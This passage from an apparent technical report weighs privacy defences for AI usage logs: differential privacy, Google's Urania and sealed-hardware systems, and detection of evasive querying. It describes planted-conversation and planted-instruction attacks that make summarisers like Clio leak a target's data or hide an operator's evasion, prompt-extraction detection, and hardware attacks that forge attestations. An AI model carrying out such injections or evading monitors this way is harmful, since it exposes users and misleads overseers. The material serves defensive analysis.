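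Annamalai and colleagues also cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as evidence that people can insert conversations in bulk. One of the seven areas of misuse it covers is distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. This supports their claim that an attacker could get enough accounts, but the incentives differ, because a distiller benefits from every answer, while someone who plants conversations gains nothing unless both his and the target's end up in the sample. Anthropic also disrupted the operations it describes, so planting conversations on that scale would risk detection.

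Anthropic is probably right that, in a one-off study of consumer chats, planting conversations is a poor way to learn about a chosen person. An attacker who did not care whom they exposed would have better odds, because they could pursue many targets at once. Annamalai and colleagues have not tested attacking many targets at once, and conversations planted for one target might interfere with those planted for another.

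Regular releases call for more caution because an attacker can try again each time. An audit could resolve much of the uncertainty if volunteers agreed to have invented secrets placed in a real sample, and if a team like Imperial's could plant conversations before Anthropic drew that sample. The share of secrets recovered would measure how well the whole system protects privacy, including the sampling and the human reviewers.

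### Business traffic remains untested

Neither the attack nor the audit tested conversations from business accounts. The attack used synthetic medical chats and app requests, and the audit covered users on Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans. Operator B therefore cannot tell from either result whether its plans are safe.

A business may be an easier target than an individual. A competitor already knows which drugs operator B sells, just as the attacker in the tests knew each patient's age and symptom. An early look at a product plan could also be worth far more to the competitor than a stranger's diagnosis. Company software tends to send many similar requests, so at least one of them is more likely to be in the sample. However, a provider can verify the identity of business customers and set its minimums by number of operators, which would make a fake crowd harder to assemble.

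An overseer looking for evasive querying must also deal with the fact that the suspect writes part of the text the model summarises. If a planted instruction can make Clio include a patient's disease, operator A might be able to write one that makes its 60 rewordings look like routine licensing questions. Anthropic treats attempts to skew a study's findings as a problem of research integrity, which is reasonable for research on how people use Claude. In enforcement, a planted instruction could hide operator A or cast suspicion on operator B, so an overseer should not clear or accuse anyone based on a cluster description alone.

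## Differential privacy for usage reports

A minimum group size fails against planted conversations because the attacker can write every conversation in the group except one. Even then, differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a report can reveal about any one contributor. The provider adds random noise to its results so that a report would look much the same with or without that contributor's data. The noise makes the figures less accurate. How well it protects a business depends on what the provider counts as one contributor.

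### The definition

Suppose a program M turns a log into a report and makes some random choices along the way. Let x and x′ be two logs that are identical except that one of them also contains a single contributor's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of logs and every set E of possible reports,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Adding or removing one contributor can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose the report would mention inhalers 10% of the time without operator B's data. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including B's data can raise that probability to at most 11%. Increasing ε to 1 raises this limit to 27%.

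The inequality must hold for every pair of logs, including a log in which an attacker wrote everything except operator B's data, so the attacker cannot weaken it by planting more conversations.

The allowance δ covers rare outcomes that exceed the e^ε limit. It must be tiny, because a program that published the whole log with probability δ, and an empty report otherwise, would satisfy the definition. A typical value is 10⁻⁵.

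For each ε, the table shows how far a report could raise a competitor's suspicion that operator B's inhaler queries are in the log, assuming δ = 0.

| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | A 1% suspicion can rise to | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2.4 | 11 | 10% | 92% |
| 5.2 | 181 | 65% | 99.5% |
| 6 | 403 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 25 | 72 billion | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

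These are upper limits, and they cover only what B's own data adds to the report. If most makers of tablet drugs ask about inhalers, a competitor may suspect that B does too, but it would have reached nearly the same conclusion from a report that left B out.

### How much noise a count needs

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is the Laplace mechanism. The provider computes the true count and adds a random number z from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

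(1 / 2b) × e^(−|z| / b)

Values near zero are the most likely, and the scale b sets how widely they spread. About 95% of the time, the noise is between −3b and 3b. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, gives the standard rule for choosing the scale:

b = Δ / ε

The sensitivity, Δ, is the most that one contributor can change the count. The rule works because shifting the noise distribution by Δ changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε.

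Suppose the provider wants to hide any single operator at ε = 1. One operator can change a count of operators by only 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1. If 40 operators had sent long runs of refused queries, the published figure would usually be between 37 and 43. A count of queries needs more noise because one operator can send many. If each operator may send up to 60 queries, the noise needs a scale of 60, and the error is usually at most 180. That is about 4% of the 4,200 queries about drug licences in the earlier example, but 45% of the 400 that small companies sent about new forms of a drug.

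The provider also has to keep each operator's contribution at or below 60 queries. It can do this by clipping, which means counting only the first 60 queries from each operator or scaling larger contributions down to 60. Clipping distorts totals that a few large operators dominate. With a cap of 60, the earlier total of 1,000 queries, of which two operators sent 700 and 250, would fall to 170. Raising the cap to 700 would preserve the true total but require noise of scale 700. The provider therefore has no good way to publish this total, which the p% rule would also have withheld.

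Noise also deals with the subtraction problem. If the totals of 4,200 and 4,140 in the earlier example each have noise of scale 60, their difference will be 60 give or take about 250, so a competitor would learn very little about operator B from it.

### How budgets add up

Someone who gets several noisy reports on the same data can cancel much of the noise by averaging them. Suppose a provider publishes a weekly count of the operators that ask about drug licences, with noise of scale 10 (ε = 0.1). If the true number stays the same all year, averaging the 52 figures cuts the typical error from about 14 to about 2.

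Basic composition adds up the ε of every report. Each report can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^0.1, so a year of 52 reports has a total ε of 5.2 and can multiply that probability by up to e^5.2, or about 181. More careful accounting can give a somewhat lower total, but it still grows with each report. Providers therefore speak of a privacy budget, which every release partly uses up.

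Liu and colleagues list two further rules that help a provider limit privacy loss. Under parallel composition, the total privacy loss from results computed on separate parts of the data is no greater than the largest loss from any one of them. Under post-processing, anything computed from a differentially private result alone adds no privacy loss, so a provider can draw charts from a noisy table or have a language model describe it.

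Parallel composition makes the privacy loss from weekly reports look small if the provider protects only single conversations. Each conversation takes place in one week and affects one report, so its total ε after a year of reports at ε = 0.1 is still 0.1. But Operator B's project runs for many weeks, and an operator that is active all year affects all 52 reports, so its total ε is 5.2.

A provider that wanted to limit each operator's total privacy loss to ε = 1 per year could use about ε = 0.02 for each weekly report. A count of operators would then need noise of scale 52 and could be off by 150. Four quarterly reports at ε = 0.25 each would need noise of scale 4, and the count could be off by about 12. For most questions about how businesses use a model, the quarterly reports would be more useful.

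### One conversation, one user or one operator

The "contributor" in the definition is the unit of protection, which can be one conversation, one user or a whole operator. A published ε means little unless the unit is also stated.

Suppose a provider protects single conversations at ε = 0.1, and operator B's staff ask their 60 questions in 60 separate conversations. Comparing the log with and without B's project means applying the definition 60 times, removing one conversation each time. The factors multiply to e^(60 × 0.1) = e^6, so the project as a whole is protected only at ε = 6. This rule is called group privacy. If the allowance δ is 10⁻⁵ for one conversation, it grows to about 0.04 for all 60, which is no longer a small chance of a serious failure.

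This could expose B. Noise of scale 10 is enough to hide one conversation at ε = 0.1. If B is the only company asking about inhalers, the published count will usually be between 30 and 90, whereas without B it would usually be between −30 and 30. A competitor could tell that somebody is working on an inhaler, and might guess who.

The table compares the three units at ε = 0.1. In this example, six employees at B sent ten queries each, the provider caps each user at ten queries and each operator at 60, and every query is a separate conversation.

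| Unit of protection | Noise scale for a count of queries | Usual error in a total of 4,200 | ε for B's whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 10 | Up to 30 | 6 |
| One user | 100 | Up to 300 | 0.6 |
| One operator | 600 | Up to 1,800 | 0.1 |

Protecting whole operators this strictly makes the total almost useless. At ε = 1 per operator, the error falls to 180, which may be acceptable. This protects B's project much better than the conversation-level guarantee does, even though the stated ε is ten times larger. A user-level guarantee falls between the two, but it makes little sense for an operator whose automated pipeline has no human users.

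Providers have mostly chosen small privacy units. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that runs on sealed hardware and whose privacy guarantee covers one upload from one device. An operator negotiating over usage reports should ask for the privacy unit and the total privacy loss per year, as well as ε.

### How Urania works

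Counts are easy to make private, but written summaries are harder, because nobody can add Laplace noise to a sentence. Urania, the system that Liu and colleagues built at Google, gets around this by publishing noisy keywords and having a language model write the summary from those. It has six steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation in up to 20 words, and a second model turns the summary into an embedding, much as in Clio.
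2. A differentially private version of k-means chooses the cluster centres. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.
3. Urania counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise, and drops any cluster whose noisy count is below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200.
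5. Urania counts how often the model picked each keyword, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts.
6. A language model receives only those keywords and writes a title and a two-sentence description.

With the limit of five keywords, one conversation can raise at most five counts by one each, so the noise in step 5 needs a scale of 5 divided by the ε for that step. Without the limit, a long conversation could raise all 200 counts, and the noise would have to be 40 times larger.

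Liu and colleagues prove that the whole process is (ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist, δ_c)-differentially private. The three ε terms come from clustering, cluster sizes and keyword counts, respectively, and δ_c comes from clustering. Each conversation belongs to one cluster, so by parallel composition the keyword counts add ε_hist only once, however many clusters there are. Writing the descriptions is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss.

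Nobody has to trust the model that writes the descriptions, because it never receives a conversation. An attacker who fully controlled it could reveal only the noisy keywords, which are already safe to publish. A planted instruction can reach the models that process the attacker's own conversation in steps 1 and 4, but it can change only which cluster that conversation joins and its five keywords. The guarantee requires ordinary software to keep conversations separate and enforce the five-keyword limit.

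The keyword list also needs protection, because the proof takes the list as given. A provider can build the list from public conversations, which reveals nothing about its own customers. It can also use the private log, adding noise to the number of conversations containing each word and keeping only words whose noisy count is high enough. Liu and colleagues used an additional ε = 1 for this step in their experiments. Because the unit of privacy is one conversation, operator B alone might get "inhaler" onto such a list if its staff asked about inhalers often enough.

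### What the noise does to the summaries

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with AI models. Clio's code is not public, so they compared Urania with Simple-Clio, a simplified version they built with no formal privacy guarantee. They measured the share of Simple-Clio's topics that also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each total ε below includes 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

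| Setting, as the paper labels it | ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting has a total ε of 5, which lets a single conversation change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to 148, and it loses more than 90% of the topics. Most of this loss probably comes from the clustering. With a smaller privacy budget, the algorithm finds fewer usable cluster centres and puts some of them where there are no conversations. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strictest.

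A better keyword list improves coverage somewhat. At the "low privacy" setting, coverage rose from 46.1% to 58.9% when a language model, rather than a program based on word frequencies, proposed the keywords.

Other results in the paper are more favorable to Urania but less convincing. A language model that compared pairs of summaries preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. But when a model scored each summary separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4. The two systems' summaries were, on average, most similar in meaning at the strictest setting, where most topics had disappeared, so average similarity is a poor measure of what a reader would miss.

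The examples show the loss of detail more clearly. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Simple-Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice this loss more than a language model does.

Noise can also push an empty cluster past the size threshold. Urania then gives the cluster random keywords, and the model writes a plausible description of conversations that never took place. This protects privacy, because an outsider cannot tell real clusters from empty ones. But an overseer should not open an investigation based on one small cluster, since it may be empty.

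### Testing the attack on Urania

Liu and colleagues tested privacy by putting one sensitive conversation among 99 ordinary ones and checking whether its presence could be detected from the summaries. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the attack scored 0.58 against Simple-Clio, the unprotected system, and 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21. Because the attack barely worked even without protection, the test provides little evidence of how well Urania protects privacy.

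CLIOPATRA, the planted-conversation attack, is a much harder test. Annamalai and colleagues ran it on a worst-case version of Urania, in which the keywords were the diseases the patients might have. The table gives the attack's precision, the share of the attacker's answers that were right.

| Models running the system | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |
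| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

Urania did better because its noise can add an unrelated disease to a description, so an attacker who finds a disease there cannot be sure that it is the target's. At ε = 50 there is less noise, and with Qwen models the attacker was right every time.

Both values are very weak guarantees. At ε = 25, an outcome that would occur once in 72 billion reports without the patient's chat could be certain when the chat is included. Suppose an attacker considers all 47 diseases equally likely. Changing the patient's disease amounts to removing one chat and adding another, so the relevant factor is e^(2ε). At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the attacker could be at most about 14% sure of any one disease. At ε = 25, the guarantee would allow near certainty.

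The lower precision at ε = 25 therefore shows that this particular attack works poorly under noise. A better attack could succeed without contradicting the proof. Annamalai and colleagues chose such large values of ε mainly for comparison with Clio's privacy checker, and they note that real deployments typically avoid them. Every private setting in Liu and colleagues' evaluation has a smaller ε, and so a stronger guarantee, but loses a good deal of detail.

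### Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations

Google has since used Urania on real traffic with a much smaller ε. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) examined how people used Gemini to make and edit images in early 2026. It reported on about 800 clusters from a random sample of 2.1 million conversations. The total ε was at most 0.04, with δ = 0 and one conversation as the unit of privacy.

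Cluster size probably explains much of the improvement, because the same noise does far less harm to a large cluster. The study had roughly 2,500 conversations per cluster, while Liu and colleagues aimed for about 150 in Simple-Clio.

Random sampling also reduces ε, because nobody outside can know whether a given conversation was in the sample. If each conversation has a probability q of selection and the analysis of the sample costs ε₀, the guarantee for the full log is

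ε = ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1))

For example, if Google had kept one conversation in 1,000, an analysis with ε₀ = 3.7 would have had an overall ε of about 0.04. The paper's section on privacy accounting gives only the total, so a reader cannot tell how much of the protection comes from sampling and how much from noise.

An ε of 0.04 strongly protects a single conversation, but the protection weakens for a user who has many. Some users were businesses, and the clusters include packaging design, product images for online shops and logos, which may concern unannounced products. A small company that refined one design over 60 conversations would have a guarantee of only ε = 2.4, under which the report could raise a competitor's suspicion from 50% to 92%.

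The privacy protection also prevented Google's researchers from reading conversations to check whether the model had classified them correctly, and they describe the findings as directional rather than precise. That caution is needed for the country rankings, where adjacent ranks are often 0.1 percentage points apart. The researchers could not link a user's conversations either, so a study of this kind would miss a series of reworded questions spread across them.

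### Protecting everything one operator sends

Liu and colleagues left user-level protection as an open problem. Limiting each conversation to five keywords is not enough, because a user with many conversations can influence the cluster centres and the keywords of several clusters at once.

Razeghi's system, DP-SPIN, limits each user's total influence instead. The provider first fixes a list of concepts, using public data or data kept separate from the log. Software then assigns each record weights on a few of these concepts, adding up to at most 1. If a user's weights total more than a cap B, the provider scales them down proportionally so that they total B. Finally, it sums each concept's weights over all users, adds noise of scale B/ε, and gives the concepts with the largest noisy totals to a language model, which writes the report.

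The same method would work for operators. Suppose each of operator B's 60 questions gets a weight of 0.7 for "drug licensing" and 0.3 for "new product forms". Its totals are 42 and 18. Capping their sum at 1 scales them down to 0.7 and 0.3, and noise of scale 1 then hides the whole company at ε = 1. The resulting report mostly reflects how many operators are interested in a subject rather than how often each one asks about it. That is usually what a provider wants to know, and it prevents a few large customers from dominating the results.

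Razeghi tested user-level protection on Amazon and Yelp reviews with a cap of 1. When the system added noise to every concept before choosing the top ten, the chosen concepts kept nearly all the weight of the true top ten. When it used part of the privacy budget to choose concepts first, it did worse at small values of ε. These results are encouraging, but reviews of beauty products and restaurants cover a narrower range of subjects than a chat log.

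DP-SPIN's main drawback is that its fixed list, like OpenAI's fixed labels, covers only concepts that someone thought of beforehand, while Urania can form new clusters. Rare concepts also tend to disappear. In a separate test that protected single records, Razeghi inserted records about one known concept, and the system seldom reported the concept when there were only a few such records. Noise that hides operator B's unusual project will also hide operator A's unusual persistence.

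DP-SPIN also includes a program that compares the model's report with the noisy figures and rejects unsupported claims. This addresses a separate problem from privacy, since a model could misstate figures that are safe to release. The program cannot check whether the noisy figures are close to the true ones.

A provider that wants to discover new subjects with Urania could use at most one random conversation from each operator. Adding or removing an operator would then change only one record, so Urania's ordinary guarantee would protect each operator as a whole. But with 20,000 operators, the provider would have at most 20,000 conversations to cluster, about a hundredth of Google's sample. At that size, a strict ε would probably leave only the broadest subjects.

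## Processing logs on hardware that staff cannot inspect

Differential privacy limits what a published report reveals, but the program that adds the noise has to read the log first, and whoever runs that program can usually read the log too. A provider therefore has to control both who can see the records during the analysis and what the result reveals. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor designed to stop the machine's owner from reading its contents, controls only who can see the records. If a program running there publishes the sentence "a small Irish drug company is planning an inhaler", it reveals operator B's secret even though no employee opened the log.

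### How the hardware proves what it is running

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) explains that a trusted execution environment isolates a program from all other software on the machine, including the operating system, and encrypts the program's memory. The environment can also prove to someone elsewhere which program it is running. This proof is called attestation.

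To ask for an attestation, an operator's software sends the hardware a fresh random number, called a nonce. The hardware computes a hash of the program's code and signs both with a secret key that never leaves the chip:

attestation = Sign(secret key; Hash(code), nonce)

The operator's software checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the hash with the expected value. Any change to the program would change the hash, and the nonce stops a server from replaying an old attestation.

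*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares the main types of sealed area, which vary in size. Intel's SGX seals selected parts of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP seal a whole virtual machine, a software-made computer that shares a server with others. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processors that large language models need. Data loses the protection when it leaves the sealed area for an ordinary database or tool.

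An operator cannot tell what a program does from its hash. The provider therefore has to publish the source code in a form that anyone can compile to get the same hash. It also needs a public log of approved programs that nobody can edit without being detected. Without this log, the provider could show auditors a harmless program and run a different one on a few customers' records.

### Google's system, from upload to release

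The Google system that Cheu and colleagues describe puts these parts together. One of its uses is to find out what people record with Recorder, a transcription app on Google's Pixel phones. A transcript passes through six steps:

1. The phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs on sealed hardware. It checks that the public log lists the key service's software.
2. The phone encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy, which must also be in the public log. The policy names the programs that may decrypt the transcript and fixes their privacy settings.
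3. Ordinary servers store the encrypted transcript and pass it along. The key service gives the decryption key only to sealed programs that match the policy.
4. Inside the sealed area, Google's Gemma language model reads the transcript and assigns it a topic. The software then resets the model completely, so nothing carries over to the next person's transcript.
5. A sealed program counts the topics, caps how much each upload can contribute, and adds noise.
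6. Before the noisy counts can leave the sealed area, the key service must record that the program has used these uploads. The policy limits how many results each upload may contribute to.

The key service keeps this record of use alongside the decryption keys. If Google restarted the service to wipe the record and use the privacy budget twice, it would also destroy the keys to the data.

Analysts cannot look at the data to choose a sensible cap for step 5, so the system estimates one from a random part of the uploads, aiming for the 83rd percentile of what one upload contributes. This estimate could reveal someone's data. Suppose an attacker combines Alice's upload with 99 fake ones, 82 that each touch one topic and 17 that each touch two. The exact 83rd percentile is then one if Alice's upload touches one topic and two if it touches two. Google adds noise to the estimate to prevent this,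 so the system resists planted data when estimating the cap as well as in the final counts.

Cheu and colleagues concede that outsiders cannot verify deletion. The key service erases each key when it expires, which makes the upload unreadable, but it relies on a clock that Google controls. Google does have a reason to keep the clock accurate, because phones reject keys with the wrong dates.

### Deployments, scale and privacy settings

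According to *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025), Google first used the underlying technique in Gboard, its phone keyboard, and later in Recorder. Recorder uploads some transcripts from users who have switched on the "Improve for everyone" setting, and a four-billion-parameter version of Gemma sorts them on AMD SEV-SNP processors.

Lagzdin and Ramage give a privacy setting of ε = 1 per user for a published chart of Recorder topics. Cheu and colleagues give no ε for the deployment and say that the system's guarantee currently covers a single upload. Both descriptions can be right if each user contributes only one upload to the chart. If ε = 1 applies to each upload, a user with five uploads would have a guarantee of only ε = 5. Google plans to regroup uploads by user inside the sealed area, so that the guarantee would no longer depend on how often a phone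 uploads.

The system is meant to handle billions of uploads a day, but its language model processes far fewer inputs. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports up to roughly 100,000 in one batch, all on ordinary processors. At that size, the 1.2 million requests in a 90-day log of 20,000 operators would need about 12 batches. Models with more than 20 billion parameters face serious speed and memory limits, so Google intends to add sealed graphics processors. Until it does, a provider that copied this design would have to judge misuse with a small model, which might struggle to tell operator A's rewordings from operator B's planning.

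### Limiting a log to an agreed misuse test

A provider could use the same design to reassure its operators. Operator B's requests would enter the log encrypted, under a policy that allows only the agreed misuse test to process them. The test might release only a yes or no for each account. B's software could check the public log to confirm that the policy allows no other use of the records, such as research for the provider's sales team.

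However, the policy covers only the encrypted copy. A Recorder transcript starts on the user's phone, so Google never needs to hold it in readable form. An AI provider's model needs operator B's question in readable form to answer it, and the provider could keep a second copy at that point. To rule this out, the provider would have to run the model on sealed hardware too. Cheu and colleagues say Apple and Meta already do this for some AI features.

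Attestation also shows which program ran, but not whether that program works well. If the test only counted refused questions, it would flag operator B along with operator A, and the hardware would sign both results. The hardware would also sign a "no" that operator A had obtained with a planted instruction.

Google's policy lets analysts change the language model's prompt whenever they like. Google can allow this safely because the noise protects each upload whatever the prompt is. A verdict on one account cannot be protected this way, since noise strong enough to hide the account would also hide the verdict. The policy for a misuse test would therefore have to fix the prompt, the model and the form of the answer.

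Publishing all of this would let operator A try rewordings until they passed the test. A sensible compromise is to publish only a hash of the prompt and let an independent auditor read the prompt. Operator B could then confirm that the provider used the prompt the auditor approved, but it would have to trust the auditor to judge whether the prompt is fair.

### Comparing secret records with a language model

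Duddu and He's trusted model environment lets several parties put secret records into one sealed area, where a language model answers an agreed question about them. In one example, two organisations that each hold a list of suspicious bank accounts want to learn which types of illicit activity appear on both lists, without showing each other the accounts. Two AI providers could use this to look for evasive querying spread across both their models, which neither would see in its own log.

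Even when the model is sealed, a party can ask a question designed to make it repeat another party's secrets. Duddu and He therefore train the model to resist such questions. A second model checks each answer and rewrites it if it reveals anything on a list of protected details. The main model also pads every answer to a fixed length, because the time it takes to write an answer would otherwise reveal its length.

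In tests, the system ran on Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100. In the task closest to the bank example, several parties held sets of short Wikipedia texts, and the model had to name the categories that all the sets shared. The table gives the F1 score (maximum 1) and the share of attack questions whose answers leaked a protected detail.

| Model | F1, no added protection | F1, full protection | Leaks under attack, no added protection | Leaks under attack, full protection |
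|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 100% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 | 0.64 | 99% | 4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 49% | 3% |

The first leak column shows that sealed hardware alone does little to stop results from leaking information, since all three models ran inside it. The added protection works well against these attacks and reduces accuracy only slightly in two of the three models. But accuracy is modest even without it, and an F1 score below 0.7 on 14 broad categories would be a poor basis for accusing a company.

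The true leak rates are probably higher. The test counted only leaks of the protected details, which standard software chose by looking for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. It would not have counted a leak of operator B's inhaler plan. Duddu and He therefore describe their figures as a lower bound.

In a related test, the model answered questions about one party's document. Each answer took 10.5 to 11.8 seconds, including 8.6 seconds for the check, or about 40 seconds if it needed rewriting. If an overseer asked one question about each of 20,000 operators, a single H100 would need about two and a half days, or longer if reading 60 requests took more time than reading the test's short passages. Processing several operators at once would shorten this. Searching a large database is harder, because the model must read every record for every query to hide which one it needed.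 Duddu and He consider this impractical beyond 100,000 records.

Attestation itself adds less than 0.2% to the running time. The hardware signs a single hash that covers the model, the prompt, the input and the output. If an overseer later accused operator B, this record would let B confirm that the agreed model had produced the verdict from B's actual requests. B could also show that someone had left requests out, provided it had kept its own copy of them.

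### Attacks on the hardware

Everything so far depends on the seal, and researchers have broken it repeatedly since 2025.

| Attack | Made public | What the attacker needs | Hardware affected | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Physical access and a $50 device | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Corrupt or replay encrypted memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Extract secret signing keys |
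| StackWarp | January 2026 | Control of the server's software | AMD SEV-SNP | Run code inside the sealed machine |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the server's software | AMD SEV-SNP | Read and change memory, forge attestations |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Control of the server's software, brief physical access and a device costing under $200 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Make the processor read old data as current |
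| Skyfall | November 2026 | Control of the server's software | AMD SEV-SNP | Read memory |
| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the server's software and start-up firmware | AMD SEV-SNP | Read and change memory, forge attestations |

The three physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM's board behaves normally while the server starts up, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). DDRop's board can silently discard an update to memory because the processor does not check that encrypted data is the latest version. Manufacturers left out that check so they could protect large amounts of memory, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*.

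AMD and Intel decline to defend against someone who can open the server. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD responds to TEE.fail that physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no fix. Intel (2025) takes the same position, as it did on similar earlier attacks. Nobody had found TEE.fail in real use when The Hacker News (2025) covered it. This is only mildly reassuring, because maintenance staff could carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace, according to KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop it.

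Attacks through software are easier to fix. AMD rated StackWarp low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server processors had been available since July 2025, six months before the researchers published. AMD lists fixes dated August 2026 for Skyfall and Mior, but it planned to send server makers the necessary firmware only in November and December.

Forged attestations are the most damaging result, because an operator's software would then send its records to an unsealed machine. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that forges them by misdirecting data inside the processor so that its security chip sets up the protection incorrectly. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack works every time. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of an older AMD server chip, EPYC Milan.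 Someone with that secret could presumably make an unpatched server report up-to-date firmware, so checking the reported version would not help.

An attacker can also learn from side channels, which are outward signs of what a sealed program is doing, such as its timing, power use and pattern of memory access. *TDXRay* (2026) traces which parts of memory a machine sealed with Intel TDX is using. According to its summary, most deployments leave such leaks out of their threat model, and developers lack practical tools to measure them. AMD replied that the techniques are already known and out of scope, and advised developers to write code whose timing does not depend on secrets. Encryption software is often written this way, but this is much harder to do for a language model that reads text of varying length. Google's system does not yet protect against side channels either.

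Sealed and patched hardware protects logs well against a curious employee with no access to the server room, or a thief who copies the stored log. It protects them much less well against a provider that owns the building and controls the servers, because that provider could attempt every attack in the table. In Google's design, the obvious target would be the key service, which holds the keys to all unexpired uploads. An operator can reduce the risk by insisting that the sealed machines belong to a separate cloud company, so that the provider would need that company's help to tamper with them.

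### Splitting the data between two servers

Another approach avoids special hardware by splitting each secret figure between servers run by two organisations. The best-known design is Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017. To report 60 queries, operator B's software picks a random number from 0 to 999, such as 731, and sends it to the first server. It sends 329 to the second, because 731 + 329 = 1,060, which leaves 60 when the servers ignore the thousands. Neither server can work out B's figure from the number it receives. Another operator reports 45 queries as 208 and 837. The first server's numbers add up to 939 and the second's to 1,166. Together these make 2,105, which gives the correct total of 105.

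The protection fails if the two organisations share their numbers with each other, so an operator has to trust at least one of them not to. Fake participants can also defeat it, as they can a minimum group size, so some later systems have each participant add a little noise.

This method works for counting but is too slow for analyzing free text. Duddu and He cite a system that takes about five minutes per token, or piece of a word, to run a language model with seven billion parameters on split data. At that rate, a 25-token summary of one conversation would take about two hours. Trusted execution environments typically slow a model by less than 7%.

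An operator could have its own software read the text and send only the split counts. This would work for a survey of honest businesses, but not for detecting evasive querying, because operator A would control the counting software and could report zero.

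## Finding evasive querying in logs

An overseer cannot expect operator A to report itself, so it has to look for evasion in the provider's log. Software can measure several signs of evasion there, but honest operators produce them too. Comparing many conversations makes it easier to find a series of related requests, but helps much less in determining why someone sent them.

### Four signals and their honest causes

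*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists warning signs for 14 kinds of threat and the records needed to spot each one. It is a position paper without measurements. The first three signals in the table come from its list, and the fourth comes from Anthropic's investigations of linked accounts.

| Signal | Log fields it needs | How an honest operator produces it |
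|---|---|---|
| Successive queries are very similar | Account, time, request text | A team works through versions of one plan, or software fills in a template |
| The account returns to a refused subject | Account, time, request text, answer | The refusal was wrong or unclear, or the operator has changed its plan to comply |
| Requests gather where a small change turns a refusal into an approval | Account, request text, answer, safety score | Compliance staff ask only about hard cases because they already know the easy answers |
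| Several accounts act together | Account, time, request text, network address | Each department of a company has its own account |

The simplest measure of similarity is edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for runs of prompts with low edit distances. If operator A asks "May we sell the inhaler as a sample?" and then replaces "sample" with "refill", the edit distance is 5. If operator B asks whether a 10 mg dose needs a new licence, then whether a 20 mg dose does, the distance is only 1, although B is now asking about a different product. By this measure, operator B looks more suspicious than A. Embeddings compare meaning instead of spelling, but they would probably put both pairs close together.

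A detector can also examine groups of queries. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes one designed to detect attempts to extract an operator's hidden instructions to its model. It groups similar queries and scores each group by its size and how alike its members are. A fixed cut-off works badly because normal scores vary with traffic, so the detector flags groups that score unusually high compared with the rest. This would probably find operator A, but it would also flag operator B's 60 questions about one drug.

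Image-recognition software has a similar problem. Attackers send it slightly altered copies of one picture to find a version that it mislabels, but successive camera frames are also nearly identical. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Blacklight, a similarity-based detector, flagged every sequence of highly similar images. Adding a check on how the software's scores changed over time removed all the false alarms in the test and still caught about as many attacks. An overseer could likewise examine a rule-checking model's answers as well as the questions, but this might not work as well because a "no" contains less information than a numerical score.

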